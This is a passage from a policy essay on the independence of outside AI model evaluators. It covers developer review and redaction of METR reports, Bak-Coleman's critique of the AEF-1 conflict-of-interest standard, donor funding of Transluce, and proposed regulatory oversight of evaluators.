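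The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Even with a guaranteed fee, a small nonprofit might have to spend that money on lawyers, and it might not be able to afford to defend its report in court even if it would eventually win.

### Who controls the report

An evaluator can reach an honest conclusion but be unable to publish it. Over about two months in 2026, METR published three reports on Anthropic or its models under different terms, and received no fee for any of them.

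On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR explained this at the top of the page, but a reader can't tell which words came from Anthropic.

Anthropic had even more power over METR's review of its risk report in October. It could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR made small changes to the wording and methods after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

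A developer that can veto reports can mislead readers even if it doesn't edit the ones it allows. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports, four of them critical, and the developer blocks those four. Readers then see six honest, favourable reports and cannot know that the others exist. The October review is good evidence of what METR thought on that occasion, but a series of favourable reviews under the same terms would be much less reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

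METR's right to disclose redactions in the November assessment meant that material couldn't be removed without readers knowing, which is the most deceptive use of redaction, but readers still didn't have the missing evidence.

The letter would tighten these terms. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, and developers could redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Redaction would also have a time limit, so a developer couldn't delay a report indefinitely. Even so, Anthropic could probably have justified its November redactions under the intellectual property exception.

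Evaluators also need a developer's comments, because they can misunderstand an unfamiliar system. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. If the evaluator published the company's objections with its own response, readers could judge whether a correction concerned a fact or a conclusion.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

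After Bak-Coleman questioned evaluators' independence in November, people involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He replied on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), arguing that the standard, despite its roughly 19 pages, leaves out protections that are routine in medical and scientific publishing.

He first criticizes the checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

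He gives examples of each gap:

- One assessor on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job.

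The wording of the question supports Bak-Coleman. But a broader clause in AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A pending job offer clearly fits this description, and recent employment usually would. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so the broader duty seems to have worked in that case. METR had also announced publicly that Cunningham came from OpenAI, though the risk report did not mention it.

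The Forum could fix most of this gap by asking about the past few years and any job under discussion. A cooling-off rule would go further than disclosure. Even a one-year rule would have kept Cunningham off the parts of the May report about OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the developer it evaluates, but not by that developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

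The clause he quotes does have this gap. A competitor's stake might bias an evaluator by making it too harsh on the developer under test. The open letter is stricter. It says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, though a small investment might not count as ownership.

Bak-Coleman imagines an assessor who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before evaluating it, while their father has invested in the developer and funds the evaluator. He says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal these ties. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and its minimum recusal rule likewise covers spouses and dependents but not siblings or parents. The broad disclosure clause could cover such ties, but only if the assessor decides they are relevant. A rule about close relatives would take that decision away from the person with the conflict.

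The father in the example also illustrates the criticism that donors can have stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose. Transluce's disclosure policy is extensive but has limits. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. METR could not have accepted it under its own rules.

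Readers of Transluce's work on OpenAI can therefore learn that employees of a rival gave it more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did. However, Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. Neither percentage would include an early investor or a founder who had left but kept a large shareholding. Asking major donors to declare significant stakes in AI companies would close this gap, though some might choose to donate elsewhere.

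The hope of future access is the hardest of these problems to solve with a standard. It gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to please a developer, and readers learn little when an evaluator discloses it, because nearly every frontier evaluator has the same hope.

A contract can guarantee fees and access for its own term, but the developer decides whether to sign the next one. The letter says developers should not retaliate against evaluators, yet it would be hard to prove that a company had declined to renew a contract because of a bad report. Taking the renewal decision away from the developer would require a legal duty to admit evaluators, preferably ones chosen by someone else.

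Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes clearly captured evaluations look independent. His examples support the narrower conclusion that an evaluator can complete the checklist without revealing some serious conflicts. As in his first post, he gives no case in which a conflict changed a finding.

### Who decides whether an evaluator is independent

An evaluator that follows these rules voluntarily can lose work to one that doesn't. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, developers promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai notes that the text doesn't define independence, set qualifications for assessors or include rules for handling conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and outside reviews of assessors'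 work.

Standard contracts would stop a developer from giving its business to whichever evaluator accepted the weakest terms. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. A biased evaluator would then have more to lose from exposure. Independence rules would also be easier to enforce this way than through a promise between an evaluator and its client, since neither may want to report a breach.

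The European Union may be the first to attach official consequences to evaluators' independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes its AI Office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial and management independence. The office presented the plan to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October, but it may still change its views.

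The AI Office also checks whether developers comply with the EU's AI Act, so it could give less weight to a report from an evaluator with a low score. Developers would then have a reason to choose a more independent evaluator, even if they were paying the evaluator themselves. If the office scored METR, it would have its own conflict of interest to disclose, because it pays METR for technical advice.
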